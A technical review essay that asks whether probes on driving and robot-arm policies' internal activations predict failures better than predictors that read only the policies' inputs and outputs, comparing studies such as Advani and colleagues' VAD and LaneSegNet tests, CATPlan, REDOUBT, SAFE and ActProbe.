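Here f(F | X) is the probability that the predictor assigned to what actually happened. The usable information is the improvement over the best prediction without X:

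I_V(X → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary measure of information, and processing can't increase it. For a limited set, processing can.

For example, suppose a policy fails whenever it has to change lanes before a turn. The car's lane and the route command are each left half the time and right half the time. The policy fails when the two differ, which also happens half the time. Lane and command together determine whether the policy fails, so they carry one bit of information about failure. But a linear probe on them gets zero usable bits, because no weighted sum of the two can show whether they differ. If the policy computes an activation for "lane change needed", a linear probe on that activation gets the whole bit.

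A more flexible predictor could learn this rule from the raw inputs in a few examples. Learning from camera images takes far more data. Turgeman and Tirer calculated how processing helps when examples are limited. In their model, the examples of each class form a bell-shaped cloud in d dimensions. A classifier estimates the centres of the two clouds from N examples each and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. Its error rate is approximately

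Q(√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)))

S measures how well separated the clouds are, and Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If processing reduces the data to k dimensions without bringing the centres closer together, k replaces d in the formula. The table shows the results for centres four standard deviations apart, where S is 4:

| Dimensions | Examples per class | Error rate |
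|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3% |
| 100 | 100 | 3% |

In this example, compressing the data a hundredfold helps about as much as collecting a hundred times more examples. Turgeman and Tirer also prove that an algorithm can learn a suitable compression from unlabeled data. A policy's features could likewise reduce the number of recorded failures a predictor needs, if the features preserve the difference between failures and successes.

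Limited data can also make experiments seem to contradict the inequality. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) compared the activations of a language model, BERT, with simpler representations of individual words. In theory, the activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech, because they also identify the word. But the estimated information was higher for the activations in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes could not learn to extract all the information from a finite training set. A small drop in performance after adding activations to a predictor of driving failures would likewise not show that the activations lack information.

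Comparing two predictors separately can also hide what activations contribute. Suppose a predictor that reads the plan catches 90 of 100 failures, and one that reads activations catches only the other 10. The second looks much worse, but together they catch all 100. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore train one probe on a baseline B and another on the baseline plus the activations. The difference between them estimates the incremental value:

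I_V(Z → F | B) = H_V(F | B) − H_V(F | B, Z)

### When the path is already known

For a predictor that knows the scene and the path the car actually follows, activations add nothing about a collision on that path. A collision depends on whether the car and something else reach the same place at the same time. The activations influence this only through the path. With C for the collision and U for the executed path,

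I(C; Z | X, U) = 0

This also holds for a policy that samples its path, as long as its random numbers are connected to the traffic only through that path. If the car drives into the trailer, it crashes whether or not the policy's features represented the trailer.

Activations can still help predict what the policy will do next, because the policy may change its planned path before following it. VAD plans three seconds ahead but makes a new plan as new images arrive. Its current plan may leave enough room for a cyclist even though its activations represent the cyclist only weakly. That weak representation could be an early sign that the next plan will come too close.

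Open-loop tests can't measure this benefit, because the policy never carries out its plan. Activations could add nothing about the clearance and boundary labels that Advani and colleagues used if the predictor already knew the planned path and the recorded surroundings. But their output-based predictor had no images or map, so the activations could still have supplied information about the surroundings. The inequality therefore doesn't explain why they found no clear gain.

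### Where activations should help

Experiments can check these arguments by adding activations to a baseline predictor and measuring the gain:

| Test | Expected gain from activations |
|---|---|
| The baseline reads only the plan | Possible, because the plan omits much of the scene |
| The baseline reads images but has few recorded failures to learn from | Largest here, shrinking as the number of recorded failures grows |
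| The baseline reads the full input history and the plan, and has ample data | Close to zero |
| The policy samples its path and the baseline reads only the scene | Large after the noise enters the network, none from the sampled choice before that |
| The policy has a longer memory than the baseline | Some gain, until the baseline receives the same history |
| The policy's features merge a hazard with an ordinary scene | No help in telling the two apart from any layer after the merge |

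If activations still improve failure prediction with ample data and a powerful predictor, the input-output baseline is probably missing something that affects the policy, such as a sensor, an earlier image or the random seed.

Another test is to replace the policy's activations with those of a different network that has seen the same scenes. If they improve failure prediction just as much, the gain comes from features that make the scene easier to interpret and reveals little about the policy itself. Some early evidence comes from language models. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), probes predicted whether a model's mathematical answers were correct as well from other models' activations as from its own. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) traces most of the advantage of internal probes to information already in the model's output scores. When Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added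 activations to a strong baseline in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, AUROC rose by only about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on another.

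## Driving tests of what access to activations adds

The direct way to measure what activations contribute is to add them to a strong baseline. Advani and colleagues did this for two driving models in September 2026. A probe on the activations predicted both models' failures well. But predictors without activations did better on most measures, and adding activations did not clearly improve them.

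The marginal value of activations is how well they predict failure by themselves, and their incremental value is how much they improve a prediction that already uses other information. For example, a driver's age has marginal value for guessing how many years they have held a licence, but no incremental value to someone who has already seen on the licence when it was first issued.

One of the two models was VAD, the driving policy from the street example. The other, LaneSegNet, turns images from seven cameras into a map of the lanes around the car, but it doesn't drive.

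### Three questions

Advani and colleagues asked three questions about each model. Do its errors increase when its activations are unlike those from training? Can a probe trained on recorded failures predict new ones from the activations? And does a predictor that already has the model's outputs improve when it also gets the activations?

The question about unusual activations is tested with a novelty score, and the other two with small trained networks. For VAD, the probe reads the 512 numbers from which the policy computes its plan. The output-based predictor has the same design but reads 24 numbers describing the car's state, the route command and the planned path. The combined predictor reads all 536 numbers.

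They chose everything, including the alarm thresholds, using training data and used the validation drives only for the final scores. They split the training data so that related frames, which are often nearly identical, stayed together.

To judge whether activations helped, they compared the two predictors on the same frames:

Δ = AUROC(outputs and activations) − AUROC(outputs)

They then repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the validation drives, drawing whole groups of related frames each time. The middle 95% of the differences in score is the 95% confidence interval. If it includes zero, the data don't show whether activations help or hurt. Both predictors are scored on the same resample, so an unusually hard set of drives tends to lower both scores and affects the difference less.

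### VAD's failures

Novelty predicted VAD's failures by displacement or collision little or no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.500 for the novelty of the front-camera features and 0.526 for that of the bird's-eye-view grid. But this was a weak test of the grid, because Advani and colleagues averaged each feature over all 40,000 cells, and a strange object that covers a few cells would hardly change the average.

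The trained predictors did far better. The table shows their AUROC for each type of failure:

| Failure | Activations | State, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement over 2 m, or collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Displacement over 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Cross-track error over 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading off by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Clearance under 1 m | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |
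| Boundary contact | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding activations lowered the score in four of the five comparisons. These small drops probably come from training a network with 512 extra inputs on limited data. The one gain, 0.003 for heading, is too small to distinguish from chance.

Of 1,000 frames, about 314 are failures by displacement or collision. Discarding the 200 frames with the highest predicted risk leaves 160 failures if the predictor uses activations, 136 if it uses outputs and 141 if it uses both. Discarding 200 frames at random would leave about 251.

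The displacement, cross-track and heading labels depend partly on the plan, which gives the output-based predictor an advantage. Clearance and boundary contact are fairer tests because their labels depend on geometry that the output-based predictor never receives. It still predicted boundary contact better than the activation-based predictor did, perhaps because a fast or sharply turning car is more likely to touch the edge.

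For clearance, the activation-based and output-based predictors performed about equally well, and neither was very good. Their average precision was 0.226 and 0.229 respectively, compared with about 0.128 for guessing. A more elaborate probe, which used attention to relate the plan to VAD's features for 32 road users, did no better. There is no result for the two predictors combined, so they could still be catching different failures. This is the most important gap in the results for VAD, since clearance is the label closest to an actual collision with another road user.

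### Weak baselines

A less careful study of VAD could have reached the opposite conclusion. These are the scores for displacement or collision when the baseline gets only part of the available information:

| What the predictor reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| State and command | 0.753 |
| Path and command | 0.815 |
| Activations | 0.844 |
| State, command and path | 0.900 |

Activations predicted failures better than the car's state or the planned path alone, but much worse than the two together. A study that compared activations with only the state or only the path would have concluded that engineers need access to the network.

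The combination is probably so much stronger because the same plan can require braking or not, depending on the car's speed. If VAD plans to cover 15 metres in the next three seconds, a car travelling at 5 metres per second can hold its speed, but one travelling at 15 must brake hard. A predictor that reads only the plan or only the speed can't detect that braking. VAD's activations may reflect both the plan and the car's motion, which would give them an advantage over either source alone even if they contained no information unavailable to an outside observer.

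### Turning and driving straight

High scores can also overstate how well a predictor works. The heading label compares the directions of the planned and human paths in the final second. Heading failures are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the route command alone reaches an AUROC of 0.795. Within sharp turns, every predictor Advani and colleagues tested performed close to chance, including those with overall scores above 0.9.

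For example, suppose a policy drives straight in 800 frames and fails in 16 of them, and turns in 200 frames and fails in 100. A predictor that gives every turning frame the same high score and every straight frame the same low score can't distinguish the turning frames that fail from those that succeed. Yet 86% of the failures and only 11% of the successes get the high score, so its AUROC is 0.87.

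Cross-track errors show a milder form of the problem. They occur in 24.7% of frames on nearly straight paths and 52.5% of frames on strongly curved ones. On the strongly curved paths, the best AUROC was about 0.70, compared with 0.909 overall.

A warning that merely identifies turns is of little use, because a navigation system could provide it. The comparison between activations and outputs also becomes less informative, because both indicate that the car is turning. Much of each predictor's score comes from that easy distinction, which leaves less room for a difference to appear. Activations would be most valuable if they could separate good turns from bad ones, but for heading errors, neither the probe nor the output-based predictor could do that.

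### Errors in LaneSegNet's maps

Advani and colleagues labelled LaneSegNet's failures by the error in its predicted lanes, not by a planned path. They matched each predicted lane within 25 metres of the car to a real one. For the centrelines and edges of each pair, they measured the distance from every point on one line to the nearest point on the other, in both directions, and averaged the results. A frame failed if the average over all matched lanes was more than half a metre.

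| What the predictor reads | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image activations | Novelty score | 0.679 |
| Bird's-eye-view activations | Novelty score | 0.729 |
| Both kinds of activations | Trained network | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes | Trained network | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes and activations | Trained network | 0.811 |

Novelty worked much better here than for VAD. One reason may be that Advani and colleagues averaged the bird's-eye-view features separately in each quarter of the grid, which preserved some information about location. Another may be that unfamiliar roads are harder to map, while many of VAD's failures are small differences in speed on ordinary roads.

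The best predictor used 167 measurements of the predicted map, such as the lengths and curvature of the lanes, how evenly spaced their edges were, and LaneSegNet's confidence in the lanes. A map can show signs of error even without a comparison to the real road. For example, if a lane doubles in width over ten metres or appears twice in nearly the same place, the map is probably wrong.

Adding activations changed AUROC by −0.0135, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0347 to 0.0080. When Advani and colleagues trained the predictors with and without activations five times each from different random starting points, the average change was +0.0061, with an interval from −0.0158 to 0.0273. Combining the output-based predictor's score with that of a separate predictor trained on activations raised AUROC by 0.0069, again with an interval that included zero.

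These intervals make a large benefit from activations unlikely for this model and this kind of predictor, though they don't rule out a small one. Even if the gain from combining scores is real, it hardly matters in practice, since discarding the 400 most suspicious of 1,000 frames would leave about 137 failures instead of 141.

However, the label measures only lanes that LaneSegNet predicted and that match a real lane, so a frame can count as a success even if the model misses a lane completely. Activations could help predict such failures, since they might contain a trace of the missing lane when the predicted map does not, but the experiment could not have shown this benefit.

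### How far the results reach

Advani and colleagues tested two models and don't claim that the result holds for all driving networks. All their data came from recordings, so VAD's plans never affected its later inputs. Their predictors were deliberately small, and larger ones might extract more from the activations. They also didn't test changed conditions, such as training a predictor in dry weather and using it in snow.

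The choice of activations matters too. VAD's 512 numbers come from just before the plan, so they unsurprisingly add little information beyond the plan. Earlier features, from the images or the bird's-eye-view grid, might contain more of what the plan leaves out, but Advani and colleagues didn't add them to VAD's output-based predictor.

Other driving studies cover some of these gaps, but each of them compares activations with a weaker baseline.

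### CATPlan against a better rule

CATPlan, the collision predictor that uses VAD's or UniAD's features, beat a rule based on the policy's outputs by 55% in average precision. But that rule was no better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence about how much activations add beyond the policy's outputs.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the CATPlan study, used a much better rule. The rule predicts a collision if the planned path comes within a metre of where the policy forecasts that another road user will go. The study labels frames with the same test, but uses where road users actually went. When given these true positions instead of the forecasts, the rule reproduced the label in every frame. Its errors with forecasts therefore come from road users that the policy fails to detect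 or forecasts wrongly.

They tested the rule, a monitor that reads only activations, and one that also reads the policy's plan and forecasts. Each cell shows AUROC and then average precision on recorded drives that the monitors had not trained on:

| Policy | Rule on outputs | Activations | Activations and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.786 / 0.366 | 0.824 / 0.360 | 0.903 / 0.618 |
| VAD | 0.716 / 0.379 | 0.851 / 0.402 | 0.907 / 0.510 |
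| GenAD | 0.769 / 0.442 | 0.873 / 0.461 | 0.903 / 0.560 |
| SparseDrive | 0.778 / 0.475 | 0.876 / 0.460 | 0.908 / 0.546 |

The activations-only monitor no longer had a clear advantage over the rule in average precision for any of the four policies. Its AUROC was higher for all four, although the difference for UniAD was within the margin of error. The results differ between the two measures because of how the rule assigns scores. The rule is precise when a forecast overlaps the plan, but this happens in only 45% to 61% of collisions. It gives all frames without an overlap a score of zero, so it can't rank them, while the activations-only monitor can.

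In the simulator, CATPlan had clearly beaten the old rule, but in the new test with UniAD, the activations-only monitor had an AUROC of 0.776 and the new rule had 0.798. The test had only 14 scenes, so that difference is well within the margin of error.

In the study by Xiong and colleagues, the monitor that reads both activations and outputs clearly had the highest AUROC on the recorded drives. This does not contradict the results of Advani and colleagues, because the study measured how much a predictor that already reads activations gains from outputs, rather than the reverse. For UniAD, adding the positions of other road users relative to the plan raised AUROC by 0.062 and average precision by 0.172. Showing what the activations contribute would require a trained predictor that reads only the plan and forecasts, which the study lacks.

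Outputs helped even though the policy computes its forecasts largely from features the monitor already had. The forecasts probably make the same information easier to use. A small network can compute a distance more easily from two positions than from two lists of abstract features.

The study's best evidence that activations contain information missing from the outputs comes from collisions with objects the policy didn't detect, which make up 11% to 21% of collisions. These objects don't appear in the policy's forecasts, so the rule has no position to compare with the plan. Yet the activations-only monitor ranked these collisions above safe frames with an AUROC between 0.818 and 0.893, about as reliably as it ranked collisions with detected objects. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the activations carry information about the undetected objects.

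The monitor may instead have learned that collisions are more common in dense traffic, a pattern that an output-based predictor could perhaps also recognise. A good ranking also did not always lead to an alarm. With the threshold set to flag 10% of safe frames, the activations-only monitor caught 12.5% of UniAD's collisions with undetected objects, compared with 56.9% of its collisions with detected ones.

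The two studies also got different results from VAD's activations. Advani and colleagues predicted clearance under a metre with an AUROC of about 0.70, while Xiong and colleagues got 0.851 for a similar label on the same dataset. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the two groups measured distance differently and counted different shares of frames as failures (12.8% and 7.7%, respectively). Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that Advani and colleagues might have got a higher score from VAD's activations with a different probe.

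### REDOUBT in closed-loop driving

In *REDOUBT* (2025), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested predictors on four policies while they drove in simulation. The policies receive a map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images. Each policy proposes several paths and gives a probability for each.

REDOUBT has two parts: a novelty score computed from the policy's encoding of the scene, and a network trained to predict collisions, departures from the drivable area, and deviation from the human driver.

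Wang and colleagues had no records of violations to train on, so they computed substitutes from the geometry of the scene. They covered the car with circles of radius R and calculated a penalty for each circle at each step of the path:

φ(d) = max(0, e^(R − d) − 1)

Here d is the distance in metres from the circle's centre to the nearest obstacle. With a radius of 1 metre, the penalty is zero at a distance of 1 metre or more, 0.65 at half a metre and 1.72 at zero. The network learned to predict whether the total penalty for a path, averaged over its steps, would exceed a threshold. The penalty for leaving the drivable area grows linearly.

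The baseline was a confidence score computed from the probabilities of the proposed paths. Wang and colleagues also report results for their network without this score, which allows a comparison of the sources. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four policies:

| Violation | Other traffic | Path probabilities | Trained network | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Ignores the car | 0.599 | 0.682 | 0.727 |
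| Collision | Reacts to the car | 0.657 | 0.721 | 0.757 |
| Leaving the drivable area | Ignores the car | 0.599 | 0.770 | 0.775 |
| Leaving the drivable area | Reacts to the car | 0.671 | 0.786 | 0.795 |

Adding the trained network to the path probabilities raised AUROC by 0.10 to 0.18, far more than activations added in any of the comparisons by Advani and colleagues. Closed-loop driving could be part of the reason, since activations may help predict how a policy will change its plan. But the baseline is also very weak, because it includes the policy's confidence in its paths but not their shape or the car's speed, and the confidence score was not trained on violations. A baseline that leaves out such information can exaggerate what activations add. With VAD, adding the car's state to the path and command raised AUROC from 0.815 to 0.900 without any activations. A stronger test of REDOUBT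 would give a trained predictor the chosen path and the car's state, then add the scene encoding.

REDOUBT's two parts together catch 90.5% of potentially unsafe situations, but this headline result is not evidence about activations either. Wang and colleagues count every scene of a rare type as potentially unsafe, even if the policy drives through it without a violation. Familiar scenes with violations make up only 1.2 of the 90.5 percentage points.

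### Forecasts in rain, snow and new cities

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) tested changed conditions in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, though for a model that forecasts the paths of other road users. They trained it on 388,406 recordings from Moscow in dry weather. About a quarter of the test recordings were made in rain, in snow or in other cities, such as Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

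The forecasting model represents each road user with 128 numbers and predicts five possible paths, each with a margin of uncertainty. Wiederer and colleagues froze this model and trained a small network to estimate the model's error from the 128 numbers. They compared the network with a novelty score computed from the same numbers and an uncertainty score computed from the model's forecasts.

Each score was evaluated by discarding forecasts one at a time, starting with those it rated least reliable, and tracking the average error of the rest. A better score gives a smaller area under the curve of average error. Discarding at random gives an area of 0.536, and discarding in order of true error, largest first, gives 0.190.

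| Score | All recordings | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error estimated from activations | 0.232 | 0.222 | 0.272 |
| Uncertainty of the forecast | 0.244 | 0.232 | 0.293 |
| Novelty of activations | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

The trained network covered 88% of the distance between random and perfect ordering, and the output-based score covered 84%. Wiederer and colleagues trained only the network on actual errors, so its small lead may come from that training rather than from the activations. The lead was about twice as large in changed conditions, which would favor internal predictors if it remained in a comparison with a trained output-based predictor.

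The novelty score was the worst predictor of errors. It was the best at detecting the changed conditions, but its AUROC was only 0.568. Many recordings from another city probably look ordinary once the model has reduced them to positions, speeds and lanes.

### Object detectors

Researchers have also used activations to predict errors in object detection, which many driving systems do before planning. According to Advani and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues (2021) froze a detector and trained a classifier on its activations to flag frames where detection quality fell below a threshold. In *Run-Time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems Using Learning Representations*, Yatbaz and colleagues (2024) extended this method to detectors for cars and to changes in the data.

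In another 2024 paper, Yatbaz and colleagues monitored 3D detectors through activations from early layers. An object that the detector misses may leave a trace in an early layer that later layers discard. Later monitors of this kind include *LFA* (2026), for 2D detectors, and *TRIM* (2026), which tracks activation statistics of 3D detectors over time.

To show that a detector's activations add useful information, researchers would have to train a predictor on the detector's boxes and confidence scores, then test whether adding the activations improves it. They would also have to check which errors matter for driving. Missing a parked car on a side street can lower detection quality as much as missing a bus directly ahead, but only missing the bus is likely to cause a collision.

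## Robot-arm tests of internal and external failure detectors

Robot arms fail often, and a dropped cup does little harm, so researchers can collect the failures that driving studies lack. They can also return the arm and the objects to the same positions and repeat an attempt with one thing changed. Most usefully, they can train a predictor on some tasks and test it on others. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a real arm, and kept three tasks for testing. By comparison, CATPlan was probably trained on about seven streets.

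Roboticists usually call these predictors failure detectors, because many of them raise the alarm only once a failure has begun. The policies are mostly vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction. Many of them output an action chunk, a short sequence of planned movements. The robot carries out the first few movements, and then the policy plans again. The unused end of the old chunk overlaps with the start of the new one, so an external detector can compare the two to check whether the policy has changed its plan.

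Most of these studies compare a detector that uses activations with one that uses actions. That comparison can't show what activations add to a detector that already has the actions. Advani and colleagues measured that added value for driving.

### SAFE on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Gu and colleagues first plotted the activations of a policy called π0-FAST during ten tasks in LIBERO, a widely used robot simulator. Activations from failing attempts clustered in one region regardless of the task. In one attempt, the activations moved into this region when the robot dropped a pot. If failures on different tasks produce similar activations, a detector trained on some tasks should also work on others.

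Their detector, SAFE, reads the activations of the policy's last layer each time the policy plans. One version passes them through a small network g and adds up the results:

s(t) = Σ sigmoid(g(e(τ))), summed over all planning steps τ up to t

Here e(τ) stands for the activations at step τ. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the score never falls, and it rises quickly when the activations resemble those of past failures. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, and outputs a single value between 0 and 1. Both versions learn from whole attempts labeled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when an attempt went wrong.

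SAFE raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that changes over time:

δ(t) = μ(t) + h(t)

Here μ(t) is the average score of successful attempts at time t. Gu and colleagues choose the margin h(t) so that a given share of successful attempts, such as 90%, stay below the threshold from start to finish. With a 90% share, this method, called conformal prediction, limits false alarms to 10% of successful attempts, provided that new attempts resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Unfamiliar tasks break that condition. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such thresholds on new tasks. False alarms stayed within the target in at most 21% of runs.

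In simulation, the summing version of SAFE reached an average AUROC of 0.814 on familiar tasks and 0.780 on unfamiliar ones. Gu and colleagues compared it with eleven scores based on outputs. These measured the policy's uncertainty about its action, the spread among ten sampled actions, or the disagreement between consecutive chunks. The table shows AUROC on unfamiliar tasks:

| Policy | Simulator | Best output-based score | SAFE, summing | SAFE, LSTM |
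|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO | 0.654 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO | 0.853 | 0.804 | 0.845 |
| π0 | LIBERO | 0.752 | 0.733 | 0.711 |
| π0 (a reproduction) | SimplerEnv | 0.737 | 0.848 | 0.801 |

SAFE was clearly better in two settings, and an output-based score was slightly better in the other two. Choosing the best of eleven scores for each row favors the output-based scores. But SAFE had a bigger advantage, because it learned from recorded failures and none of the output-based scores did. The results therefore don't show how well a trained detector could do with actions alone.

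SAFE slows the policy less than methods that sample several actions. Sampling ten actions instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower, while SAFE added less than a millisecond.

### ActProbe and the trained baseline

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, built the missing trained baseline. They argue that a policy's activations mix what the robot is doing with what the scene looks like. A probe trained on a few tasks may therefore learn to associate failure with a red pot or a certain worktop, which doesn't help in another kitchen. A sequence of arm movements contains much less information about the scene's appearance.

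ActProbe computes two numbers from the actions. One measures how much the policy has changed its plan:

TCE = average of (a_old − a_new)²

The average covers all the movements that the old and new chunks have in common. The other number measures the size of the planned movements:

ACM = √(Σ a²)

Large values can indicate the oversized corrections that often come before a failure. OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so its chunks don't overlap. For this policy, ActProbe compares each action with the previous one instead. An LSTM and a small network compute a failure probability from the two numbers, the elapsed time as a fraction of the time limit, and an encoded description of the task.

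Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe and SAFE on the same 50 attempts per task. To test early detection, they used only the scores from the first quarter of each attempt. The table shows AUROC, with SAFE in its summing version:

| Policy | ActProbe, familiar tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | ActProbe, unfamiliar tasks | SAFE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.714 | 0.589 |
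| OpenVLA | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.738 | 0.679 |
| GR00T | 0.774 | 0.742 | 0.763 | 0.615 |
| π0.5 | 0.700 | 0.737 | 0.738 | 0.710 |

The two detectors were about equally good on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, SAFE's average fell from 0.765 to 0.648, while ActProbe's fell only from 0.760 to 0.738. One would expect SAFE's larger drop if it had partly learned what the training scenes looked like.

However, much of ActProbe's lead over SAFE may come from the task description. Huang and colleagues tested this with GR00T on five kinds of household task. ActProbe averaged 0.768 with the description and 0.673 with the actions alone, which is only slightly above SAFE's 0.657. SAFE might also improve if it received the description separately.

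Action signals also transfer between policies. A version of ActProbe trained on GR00T's actions predicted π0.5's failures with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the kind of task. A probe trained on one policy's activations can't be used directly on another, because the two policies' activations have different meanings.

Neither detector did well on a real robot. In 24 attempts at two new tasks, ActProbe was right 11 times and SAFE 5 times. Always predicting the more common outcome, whether success or failure, would have been right at least 12 times.

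Podolinsky and colleagues later ran both detectors and got the opposite ranking. They counted an alarm only if it came by the time the failure became apparent, which a language model had identified from video. They scored each detector by the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Guessing would score about 20% at best. With π0.5 on unfamiliar LIBERO tasks, SAFE scored 39.9% and ActProbe 26.7%. Their own probe, which also reads activations, scored 47.9%. They had trained it only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure, so that it would learn the signs of an approaching failure rather than a completed one.

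These studies also compared competing detectors, and in all three the researchers' own detector performed best on average. The policies and measures differed too, so the results don't show which source of information is better. They do show that the detectors' ranking depends heavily on what counts as an early alarm.

### Activations or elapsed time?

A simulated attempt usually ends when the robot succeeds, while a failing robot often continues until the time limit. A detector can therefore score well just by counting steps. But a step count can't warn of failure halfway through a task, because successful and failing attempts have lasted equally long at that point.

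This could have inflated the scores of both SAFE and ActProbe. SAFE's summing version adds to its total at every step, so longer attempts tend to get higher totals. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors with cumulative scores recognise failures mainly by their length. ActProbe receives the elapsed time directly. Looking only at the first quarter of an attempt may not remove the problem. Suppose successful attempts take 200 steps and failures run to a 500-step limit. If the quarter is a quarter of each attempt's own length, it ends at step 50 for a success and step 125 for a failure, so elapsed time alone can distinguish them.

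The same question applies to one of the highest scores reported for an activation probe. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, and its successes fell from 57 to 17 in 100 attempts. They then trained a linear probe on activations from layer 16 of 32 to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed attempts, it separated the last 15 steps before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972.

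Mahato and Ren's output-based baseline slightly altered the camera image several times and measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied. Its AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing. But it was not trained, so this is again a comparison with a weak baseline. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the comparison does not show whether activations add information that images or other action signals lack.

A predictor that used only elapsed time might have done almost as well as the probe. Mahato and Ren dated each failure to the first time the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress. If none of these happened, they dated the failure to the time limit. In those attempts, the steps the probe had to recognise were the last ones, which can be identified perfectly from elapsed time. The study has no elapsed-time baseline, and Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may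 be detecting progress through the task.

The training and test attempts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may also have recognised test attempts that were almost identical to ones it was trained on.

The same probe reached only 0.689 when Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it. A detector that had learned only elapsed time should have been less affected by this change, at least for failures dated to the time limit. The drop suggests that the probe had also learned something specific to the black rectangle, or that it could no longer read progress from shifted images. It would have been a poor alarm in any case, because it averaged 3.3 warnings per attempt when the image was undisturbed.

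The best evidence that activations contain more than elapsed time comes from Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. They named a feature, for example "gripper closing next", only if the description was nearly always true when the feature was active. A monitor that read only the named features detected π0.5's failures in simulation with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for one that read the full activations. This shows that a few understandable features can replace the full activations. The study did not test a monitor that reads the policy's actions, so it doesn't show that either monitor is better than one that does.

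Ahmed and colleagues did test elapsed time, though. One rule raised an alarm when an attempt had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. It responded 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while the monitor took 10 to 28. In another test, they used only the opening frames of each attempt, where length gives no information. The monitor scored 0.72 on a bell-clicking task and 0.58 on a pot-lifting task. Most pot failures happened after the opening frames, so there may have been little to detect.

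### Adding activations to action signals

Römer and colleagues came closer to measuring incremental value. Their detector, FIPER, combines two scores that need no examples of failure. A novelty score measures how unusual the camera images look in the features of the policy's own image network. An entropy score measures how much the policy's planned actions vary across several plans for the same scene. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores are high, so an unfamiliar object causes no alarm if the planned actions stay consistent.

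Across five tasks, FIPER's average accuracy, weighting successes and failures equally, was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for action entropy alone and 0.67 for novelty alone. Adding an activation-based score to an output-based one therefore raised accuracy by 0.04. Most of that gain came from one task, pushing a chair with a real robot, where accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.96. On the three simulated tasks, the gain was 0.01 or less.

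Even the chair result may not be due to activations specifically. Requiring two scores to agree removes false alarms, and a second score based on actions might have removed them too. The novelty score uses features from the start of the policy, which mainly describe the scene, so a separate image network might have worked just as well.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, built a detector that raises an alarm if either a novelty score from the policy's last layer or the disagreement between consecutive action chunks is high. In simulation with a policy called X-VLA, the combined detector raised alarms earlier than action disagreement alone but was slightly less accurate, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94 compared with 0.96. For π0.5, the combination was neither more accurate nor faster than action disagreement alone.

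The two scores caught different failures. Action disagreement worked best when the robot moved jerkily. The novelty score was often better when the robot kept repeating a failed movement or fell back on a standard movement that didn't fit the scene. Both can miss a robot that moves smoothly but stops too early or doesn't follow its instruction, because its actions and activations look normal.

FIPER and VLA-FAIL added activations to a score based on the policy's actions, but neither action score was strong because neither had been trained on failures. Trained detectors can get more out of actions, as *ActProbe* does. *Tri-Info* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.898 using only how varied a robot's actions are and how closely consecutive actions are related. Action signals are less useful for some policies. The detector in *FailureSpot* (2026) beat its rivals on π0 and π0-FAST but did slightly worse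 than them on OpenVLA, possibly because OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so its predictions don't overlap and can't be compared. None of these studies compared a detector trained on a full set of output signals with one trained on the same signals plus activations.

### From robot arms to cars

Changes of plan are the easiest of these signals to use in driving. If VAD makes a new plan after half a second, the old and new plans share five time points. Advani and colleagues gave their output-based predictor only the current plan, so adding the change from the previous plan could improve it. Kuhn's results with planned paths also suggest this. A stronger output-based predictor would leave even less for activations to add.

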